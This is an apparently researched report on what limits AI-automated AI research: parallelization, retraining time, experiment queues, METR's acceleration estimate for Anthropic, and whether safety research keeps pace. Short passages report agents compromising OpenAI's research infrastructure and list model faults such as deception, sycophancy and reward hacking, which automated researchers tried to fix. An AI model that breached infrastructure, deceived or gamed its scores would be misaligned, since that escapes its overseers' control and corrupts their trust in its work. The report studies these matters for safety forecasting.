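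### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

In all of these formulas, a company can reach any speed if it has enough of every input. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is wrong even when compute is unlimited. His example in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times.

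He therefore adds an input called parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. The amount of research a company can use is

useful research input = the smaller of (available research input, parallelization limit)

Suppose a company can run a million AI researchers but can find separate useful work for only 10,000. A second million would add nothing. Software that lets 20,000 work together would double the useful research input without adding researchers. Trammell counts Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project, as an example of such technology.

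Serial depth is one reason for the limit, since extra chips let a company run more chains of experiments but don't shorten any chain. Trying every possible model at once would avoid the chains in principle, but it is infeasible. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion weights that can each take only two values. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and a device that just stored them all would be far larger than the observable universe.

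Coordination is the other bottleneck, because a million researchers need a million different things to do and have to learn from one another's results. AI agents have some advantages in coordinating, since new copies start with everything the original knows and can share code and logs immediately. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together, after which the limit rises only as fast as the tools improve.

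His forecast depends on how fast the limit rises once AI does the research:

| Growth of the parallelization limit | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | Progress explodes, as in the usual models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research input | Progress still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating |

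Trammell thinks the limit has historically risen fast enough that a shortage of researchers usually mattered more. He claims only that almost nobody has measured the limit, not that it will constrain AI research. The limit applies to the number of researchers, so better judgement or more varied ideas could still speed up research when more copies no longer help.

He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, for a fixed period. If 100 agents achieve nearly ten times as much as ten, the work divides well. If they achieve little more, they are probably duplicating one another's work or waiting for one another's results. Better coordination software should then raise the number of agents that can work together before adding more stops helping. The fixed period matters because improvements get harder to find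 as a project continues, and that slowdown could be mistaken for a failure to work in parallel.

A version of this test could show whether large groups of agents are held back mainly by serial depth or by poor coordination. Researchers could give every agent its own machine and compare training runs of one minute with runs of one hour. Shorter runs would help large groups a great deal if serial depth were the main limit. If the agents were mostly proposing the same ideas, shorter runs would just produce duplicates sooner. NanoGPT is an easy problem to divide, though, because many small changes to it add up, so a good result there might not carry over to the search for a new training method.

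### The time needed to train each new generation

The longest wait in AI research is usually for a new flagship model to train. If AI researchers discover how to build a better AI researcher, they may have to wait months before it can start work. Chan and colleagues put the training time at three months or more for some models, and say there is no direct evidence on how much such delays could slow progress.

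Eth and Davidson accept that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but expect companies to find ways to reduce the delay. Companies could improve an existing model through short extra training, better instructions or better software around it. They could also use more efficient methods to shorten the main training run. In Forethought's example, training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times more efficient. A company could use a factor of three from that gain to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more powerful.

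Sutskever expected researchers to spend such gains on bigger models and keep training runs the same length. Eth and Davidson think fast progress would change that incentive, since a model that takes three months to train could be out of date by the time it is finished. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, provided that each run can be somewhat shorter than the last.

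Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this condition needs to be stricter. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. The model can predict a singularity, meaning infinite capability by a finite date, only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite.

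A simple example from Eth and Davidson makes the difference visible. AI researchers take two months to double their own efficiency. There are then twice as many of them on the same chips, but the next doubling needs one and a half times as much work, so it takes 1.5 months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The total is

2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months

The table adds retraining after each doubling and assumes that research stops while the new model trains.

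| Retraining time | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Singularity in month 8 |
| One month every time | 5 doublings in the first year, then a pace that approaches one a month |
| One month at first, then a quarter less each time | Singularity in month 12 |
| One month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on | 30 doublings in the first year, but no singularity |

The third row supports Eth and Davidson, because retraining delays the singularity by only four months. In the last row, every run is shorter than the one before, yet the total retraining time grows without limit. Whether the total is finite or unlimited matters little in practice, since 30 doublings amount to a billionfold improvement and physical limits would intervene long before that. A minimum retraining time that nobody can reduce does make a practical difference. If retraining takes one month every time, efficiency rises 32-fold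 in the first year.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. One reason is that the critical batch size limits how far extra chips can shorten a training run. Improvements that need no retraining have shorter loops, but someone still has to test them.

Models that treat improvement as a continuous flow have no generation time, so they can leave out this limit. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy with fully automated software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors, and get a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Their result may be a fair guide to whether growth speeds up, but it is less useful for estimating how fast growth can become once training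 runs are as short as anyone can make them.

### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

The discussion so far has assumed that faster researchers must wait for the same experiments as slower ones. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this assumption underestimates intelligence. It accepts that even brilliant, fast minds must sometimes wait for results. A one-hour run would seem to last more than a year to a mind 10,000 times faster than a person's, but that mind would have good reason to spend the year looking for a way to avoid the next wait.

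The page lists several ways a good reasoner could get around a slow test. The reasoner might realise that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or replace the slow test with many rough ones run in parallel. It could also combine several questions in one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards, or skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is true.

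Engineers already plan more carefully and try to learn more from each test when tests are expensive. Programmers try things constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails, whereas teams that build space probes plan for years and fit as many instruments as they can on board. The page's main scientific example is general relativity, which astronomers confirmed with new observations in 1919. Careful physicists had good reason to believe it earlier, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

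These examples show that thought can replace some experiments, but machine learning may offer fewer opportunities for this than physics. Einstein had a compact theory that made exact predictions, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks, and researchers still disagree about why batch normalization works. The Human Genome Project, another of the page's examples, is mixed evidence. Better methods let scientists map most of the genome in the last two years, but the project still took 13 of its planned 15 years.

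Still, even a modest ability to predict which ideas will work would speed up research considerably. Suppose one idea in 20 works and each test takes a week. A researcher who tests randomly chosen ideas one at a time needs 20 weeks on average to find a good one. If she can choose well enough that one in four of her picks works, she needs four weeks on average, a fivefold speed-up with the same chips and turnaround time. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

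Prime Intellect's speedrun is also some evidence for this, since Fable 5 got much further in a day than GPT-5.5. But a stronger model may get further just because it writes code faster and finishes more runs in a day, so progress per day is the wrong measure. A fairer test would give several generations of models the same number of runs of the same length, on a problem whose solution is not in their training data, and compare how far each one gets. Each model would also predict the result of every run before starting it.

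If newer models made more progress per run and their predictions improved, that would be good evidence that intelligence can replace experiments. The evidence would be stronger if they could also predict the results of large runs from small ones, because that would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula and give a company more useful experiments from the same chips. If newer models needed as many runs as older ones for the same gain, and only prepared them faster, the length of the runs would limit the pace of progress.

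## Measured acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute AI companies use for research because the companies keep those figures private. Outsiders learned more in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine its internal data and OpenAI published two sets of figures about its researchers.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If AI doubled the pace, it must have shortened some stages of the experiment cycle, let researchers run more experiments at once, or helped them choose better ones.

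### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. They also reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

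The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
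| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a year brings as much improvement as 23 months did before. METR offers two possible reasons the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

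Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) All these figures are for well-specified tasks, the kind agents already do best.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

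Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice at the top of the report. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it.

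METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. Without that analysis, the part that matters most for turnaround time, readers cannot tell whether jobs at Anthropic now wait longer for chips or whether the company bought enough chips to keep the queue short.

Anthropic had some reason to prefer a figure below two. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it conceded that the factor could plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks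 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may also have had a reason to prefer a higher figure, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026) and investors may like fast progress. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, because the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3.

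### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold. She measures progress by effective compute, the product of training compute and the gain from better methods. If both factors triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means achieving two years of growth in one, which is 81-fold (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or three years of their usual progress in one year.

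The general formula is

k = 2 + c/m

where k is the speed-up that methods need, and c and m are the usual growth rates of training compute and of the gain from methods, measured in logarithms. If compute grows half as fast as methods improve, k is 2.5. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Her next step allows for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the pace of discovery then rises only with the square root of labour:

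k = √L, so L = k²

Here L is the labour uplift, the factor by which AI tools increase how much researchers get done per unit of time. A k of 2 to 3 requires an L of 4 to 9.

Cotra then adds a correction for ideas getting harder to find. Fast progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. She puts the uplift needed today at perhaps 10. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose methods normally improve threefold a year, but improve 2.5 times as fast for six months. They gain a factor of 3.95 instead of 1.73, which puts them 2.28 times, or 1.19 doublings, ahead of schedule. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much labour as the last, researchers now need 1.5^1.19, or 1.62, times as much labour for the same progress. The initial uplift of 2.5² = 6.25 then has to rise to about 10.

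Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. She notes that the figure roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about twelvefold. The match is weak support for the figure, since someone who finishes a day's coding in an hour may report a large uplift even if her project still waits a week for results. When an earlier survey suggested that the model Mythos had made Anthropic employees four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the exact question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

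#### If experiments matter more than labour

The squaring step depends on the equal weights. If labour has weight b and experiment compute has weight 1 − b, the uplift is

L = k^(1/b)

| Labour's weight | Uplift if methods improve twice as fast | Uplift if methods improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

These figures don't include the correction for harder ideas. The bottom right entry is well above what even enthusiastic employees report. If experiments matter that much, either progress has accelerated less than METR thinks or something besides labour has helped.

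Uncertainty about the starting point, the overall acceleration, matters just as much. With equal weights, and with compute and methods growing equally fast, an acceleration of 1.3 requires an uplift of only 2.6, while an acceleration of 3 requires 25. METR would not be surprised by either acceleration.

Labour and compute may also be harder to substitute for each other than a Cobb-Douglas function assumes. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the weights are equal, even unlimited labour can only double the rate at which methods improve. Cotra's calculation requires more than a doubling. So if METR is right about the acceleration, and experiment compute stayed on its old trend, labour must replace compute more easily than the most pessimistic of Forethought's interviewees implied.

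#### If Anthropic also bought more experiment compute

Experiment compute may not have stayed on trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

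If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies experiment compute by K, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Under this formula, methods at Anthropic would improve 2.5 times as fast if labour and experiment compute were both multiplied by 2.5. If compute stayed on its old trend, AI would have to multiply labour by 5.3 to achieve the same speedup.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, splits METR's 80 percent into 44 points for AI labour and 36 for experiment compute. METR's confidence that training compute was not the cause does not address Tadepalli's argument, because chips for testing ideas are a separate part of the budget.

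Barlark infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from a published figure. He also assumes that each additional chip costs the same, but the cost could rise if a company has to take chips away from paying customers. Barlark says that cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute to bring AI's share back to 80 percent.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers productive enough to use them, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. The difference between labour and chips still matters for forecasting the next year, because a company can copy agents in minutes but needs money, power and data centres to add chips.

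### Measures of activity and measures of progress

OpenAI's figures mostly describe what its researchers do. In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

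OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published on 18 November and subtitled "The jagged frontier", covers inputs, process and outputs. It counts lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the capability index as outputs. Code and experiments are intermediate products of research, and only the index measures how good the models are.

The table groups the two companies' main figures by what they measure. The 46 percent figure comes from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report on the November post.

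| Measure | Company | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day | Anthropic | 8 times the 2021 to 2024 level | Activity |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | 3.1 | Activity |
| Experiments per active experimenter | OpenAI | Highest since records began in January 2025 | Activity |
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents finish alone | OpenAI | 46% | Ability of the agents |
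| Growth of the capability index | Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Progress |

An agent that works for eight hours adds one workday to OpenAI's count, whether it finds an improvement or reaches a dead end. The number of experiments is a more direct measure of progress, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. The experiments may also have been smaller.

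Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa still considers the figure informative. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as useful as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. A simple case gives a similar answer. If coding has a weight of one half in research, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. With a weight of one third, the factor is 2. If half the new lines are padding, the two results fall to 2 and about 1.6.

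Success rates on tasks are more informative, because an agent has to finish the job. At OpenAI, these rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may wait until morning for an answer, which can lengthen turnaround. In the November results, agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

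### Where the wait goes when coding is fast

Agents have shortened several stages of the experiment cycle besides coding. OpenAI staff say that agents are very good at fixing problems in internal research software. Fewer people now ask for help in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Agents also increasingly monitor training runs, so they can notice a crash at night that a person would not find until the next day.

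OpenAI describes compute as a factor that limits progress and may become more important as other obstacles shrink. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Tadepalli's post, which Barlark quotes. Another said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work.

Ten ideas instead of one can make everybody wait longer. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs arrive at random at a single machine, their lengths vary randomly, and the average wait before a job starts is

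wait = average run time × u/(1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At u = 0.8, a one-day job waits four days. If researchers submit 19 percent more jobs, u rises to 0.95 and the wait becomes 19 days. An agent that cuts coding from two days to two hours would not come close to making up for that. Large clusters with many machines and priority rules have much shorter queues than this, and managers can refuse weak proposals. But the direction is the same: if agents produce experiments faster than the company adds chips, some of the time saved on coding comes back as queueing.

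OpenAI's August figures suggest such a backlog. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Work on other models took about 85 percent of the freed chips, and the total hardly changed. Researchers could fill the chips that fast only if they had other experiments ready or could prepare them within days. However, the figures cover only one week and one kind of training, and some of the replacement runs may have been of low value.

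#### How much of the cycle was human work?

Amdahl's law gives a rough test of whether shorter human stages could explain the acceleration by themselves. Suppose Cotra is right that labour is ten times faster and methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Suppose also that each cycle yields the same progress as before, that runs take as long as before, and that researchers run no more experiments in parallel. Then

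1 / ((1 − p) + p/10) = 2.5 to 3

and p, the share of the old cycle that consisted of human work, comes out at 67 to 74 percent. The answers of Forethought's interviewees suggest a lower share. At 40 percent, as in the ten-day cycle used earlier, the speed-up is only 1.56-fold. More parallel experiments, better choices or extra chips would have to supply the rest.

The breakdown matters even more for predicting future progress. If p was 67 percent, a tenfold uplift has already taken the company to 2.5 times its old pace, and unlimited labour would take it only to 3 times. Under Cotra's Cobb-Douglas function, another tenfold rise in labour would make methods improve another 3.2 times as fast, and further increases would keep adding to the pace. Cotra writes in the subtitle that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds,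 but it will compound much less if the runs do not get shorter.

### Sceptical readings

Before METR's assessment, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had objected to purely technical accounts of AI progress. In his Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, inspired by the AI 2027 scenario of rapid self-improvement, he argued that competition between companies or countries was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025. On this view, a company that feels threatened hires more people, buys more chips and releases models sooner, so an index of its models rises faster for reasons that have little to do with agents. METR answered part of this objection by examining headcount and training compute, but how much more urgently people work is harder to measure.

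Other doubts concern Mythos Preview, which reportedly belonged to a new and larger class of Anthropic models. Sceptics, including the writer Ramez Naam, questioned whether its jump in capability was as large as it appeared. Anthropic's index might overstate the capability of Anthropic's own models, and a larger model can produce a jump that later models do not repeat. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds 9 more, progress that year looks 1.9 times as fast as usual, even though the underlying pace has not changed and the index rises by 10 points again the next year.

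Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be described this way. He thinks the internal models rule it out, because their scores continue the faster trend after Mythos. That is a good reply if those scores are reliable, but only Anthropic and METR have seen the models' full results. The lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry is also compatible with the sceptics' view.

Progress can accelerate without help from AI labour. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Those models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone cannot explain a further doubling after October 2025. Another new method could have had a similar effect, but METR credited AI instead, and the evidence that led it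 to do so is redacted.

METR's main reply to pessimists is that it saw no clear barrier to further acceleration. It had been cautious about this in July, when METR (2026) listed shortages of data, compute or experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, though it did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Their conclusions deserve some extra credence because they changed their minds against their own forecasts.

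Still, it is easy to miss that waiting time limits progress until human work speeds up. If human work took two thirds of the old cycle, few people would have called the fixed stages, which took the other third, the main problem. After a tenfold speedup in human work, the fixed stages take 83 percent of a much shorter cycle. Barlark reports that METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to keep buying chips. Both could be right, but buying chips mainly shortens the queue. It shortens a training run only up to the critical batch size.

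### Data that would settle the question

Companies could answer most of this from records they probably already have. Job schedulers normally record when each run was submitted, started and ended. Agents' logs show when work on the code began, and a researcher could note when she knew what to try next. A company could use these times to publish the median turnaround for each quarter since 2024, divided into coding, queueing, running and analysis. It would need to group experiments by size, because a shorter median might only mean that people now run smaller experiments.

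If agents have shortened the whole cycle, total turnaround should have fallen for experiments of the same size. If they have only moved the delay to other stages, coding time should have fallen while queueing or analysis time grew. Or turnaround may have hardly changed, and laboratories may be progressing faster because they run more experiments in parallel or choose them better. A company worried about competitors could publish the duration of each stage as a percentage of its 2024 level without revealing what any experiment was about. Publishing experiment compute in the same way would show whether Tadepalli's guess about Anthropic is correct.

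A security incident at OpenAI may also have created an accidental test of whether waiting for experiments still limits progress. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release paused for two weeks. Because the delay was unrelated to the quality of any team, OpenAI could compare the later progress of teams that depended on the service with that of teams that did not. The comparison would be imperfect because many of the Astra runs in those weeks tested security improvements and some researchers switched to other work. But if the affected teams had as many agents as before and still fell behind by about the length of the interruption, waiting for experiments would still be limiting their pace.

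## Whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research

The acceleration METR found at Anthropic was in capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, or measures whether they might. If agents speed up capabilities research more than safety research, companies will build stronger models without learning correspondingly more about how to keep them safe.

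Some people think AI that improves itself could produce a breakthrough in alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values, but many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up with other abilities (Fortune, 2026). Whether it would depends partly on how long safety experiments take.

### Safety experiments that take minutes, and studies that take months

Experiments on existing models can be very quick. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can feed a model some text, record its internal signals and compare them within minutes. But projects that train a separate network to interpret those signals may take days. Researchers can also fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further) and check whether its behaviour has changed, which takes between half an hour and a few hours with a small model.

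Other studies have to wait for a new model. In the spring of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks. Testing older models earlier would not have shown what these two could do. Such tests may also be getting longer. AISI found that agents perform better when they are allowed more compute, so a thorough test has to let them run longer. But AISI has also released a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, and another that helps people follow what an agent did.

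Some safety work has to wait for people or events. AISI's experiments on how AI systems persuade people needed large numbers of human participants. Outside auditors need time to conduct interviews and read evidence, as METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Monitoring after release is slow when failures are rare. If a fault appears once in a million conversations and a company checks 100,000 a day, it will wait ten days on average for the first example, and much longer for enough examples to see a pattern.

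### Claude agents and weak-to-strong supervision

The best-documented case of fast automated safety research is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a small-scale version of a problem people may face later. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they cannot fully judge. In the experiment, a weak model labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task and not the mistakes.

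The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 65 percent and the best score is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.25.

The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student model had four billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues chose small models partly so that each training run would take less than two hours. Nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked separately but shared their findings and code. When an agent had a result, it sent its predictions to a server, which returned a score called performance gap recovered (PGR).

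| | Human baseline | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Two of the researchers | Nine agents |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 agent-hours in total |
| Task | Tune four published methods | Find any method that works |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Cost | Not given | About $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour |

Each agent worked for about 89 hours, long enough for 44 two-hour runs in sequence. If each run had taken three days, the same 44 runs would have taken more than four months.

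The comparison with people is less one-sided than the scores suggest. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, which gave them many chances to overfit the score.

Tests in other settings are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47, still twice the human baseline, on coding problems. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

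Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's normal training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own predictions, and trains on the resulting probabilities. It improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The team suspects that its way of getting predictions from Sonnet 4 was too simple. The team tried only one idea, so the result is weak evidence about automated research in general, but this was the only test on a model that customers use.

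The agents' results also depended on how the team organised them. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and training. When they could choose their own steps, they ran small tests of an idea before full training, which gave them a first result sooner.

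### Why a score makes safety research fast

The PGR let an agent learn whether an idea had worked without waiting for a person to read the results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used the same approach on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small model with each method they proposed.

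Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of those shares. With shares of 90, 90 and 10 percent, the ordinary average is 63 percent but the geometric mean is 43 percent, so an agent gains little by doing well on two tests and neglecting the third. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

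The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. For all ten faults, the agents' methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards a single test instead of several, their improvements did not carry over.

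For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one fault. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and saw a score for each. The result may reflect the value of quick feedback as much as the agents' ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison.

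In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. To keep each attempt quick, the team let Sonnet 5 create training data but not new training methods. Safety experiments on a very large model can therefore be fast, at least when the faults are known and a program can look for them.

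Both studies come from Anthropic, which sells the models the agents run on. It has an interest in showing that these models can do safety research, although it did publish the disappointing result with Sonnet 4.

### Problems that nobody can score yet

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems are "fuzzier". Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to work towards if a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Somebody has to notice the fault, collect examples and build a reliable test, and each step may take longer than finding a fix.

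Without an automatic score, people also have to judge the results. The agents in that study proposed 1,601 methods, which would take one person 40 working weeks to review at an hour each. Faster agents would only add to the backlog unless they also learned to judge one another's work.

Even a good score may take days to produce, because some faults may appear only when an agent has worked on something for that long. If each of the 150 methods for one fault needed a three-day test, five machines would take 90 days to test them all, compared with the two days the agents had. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed and looking for short tests that predict the results of long ones.

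Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Current agents seem poor at designing them, since METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help by letting people train agents to judge work that has no clear score. Researchers could test these methods on problems where experts know the answer but hide it from the agents, though it would still be hard to know whether the methods also worked on problems that no expert can solve.

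Capabilities research has problems of this kind too. When Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method, they did poorly even though they had a numerical score to measure their results. But a company can usually tell fairly soon whether a new model writes better code, whereas unsafe behavior may appear only in a rare situation.

### How the mix of studies changes the comparison

Suppose a safety study takes ten weeks, of which two are human work and eight are spent waiting for participants, reviewers or a new model. If agents do the human work ten times faster, the study still takes 8.2 weeks, which is only about 1.2 times faster. The same tenfold speed-up in human work makes an interpretability study with a one-hour run about nine times faster and a capabilities cycle with six days of training 1.56 times faster, as in the earlier example of Amdahl's law.

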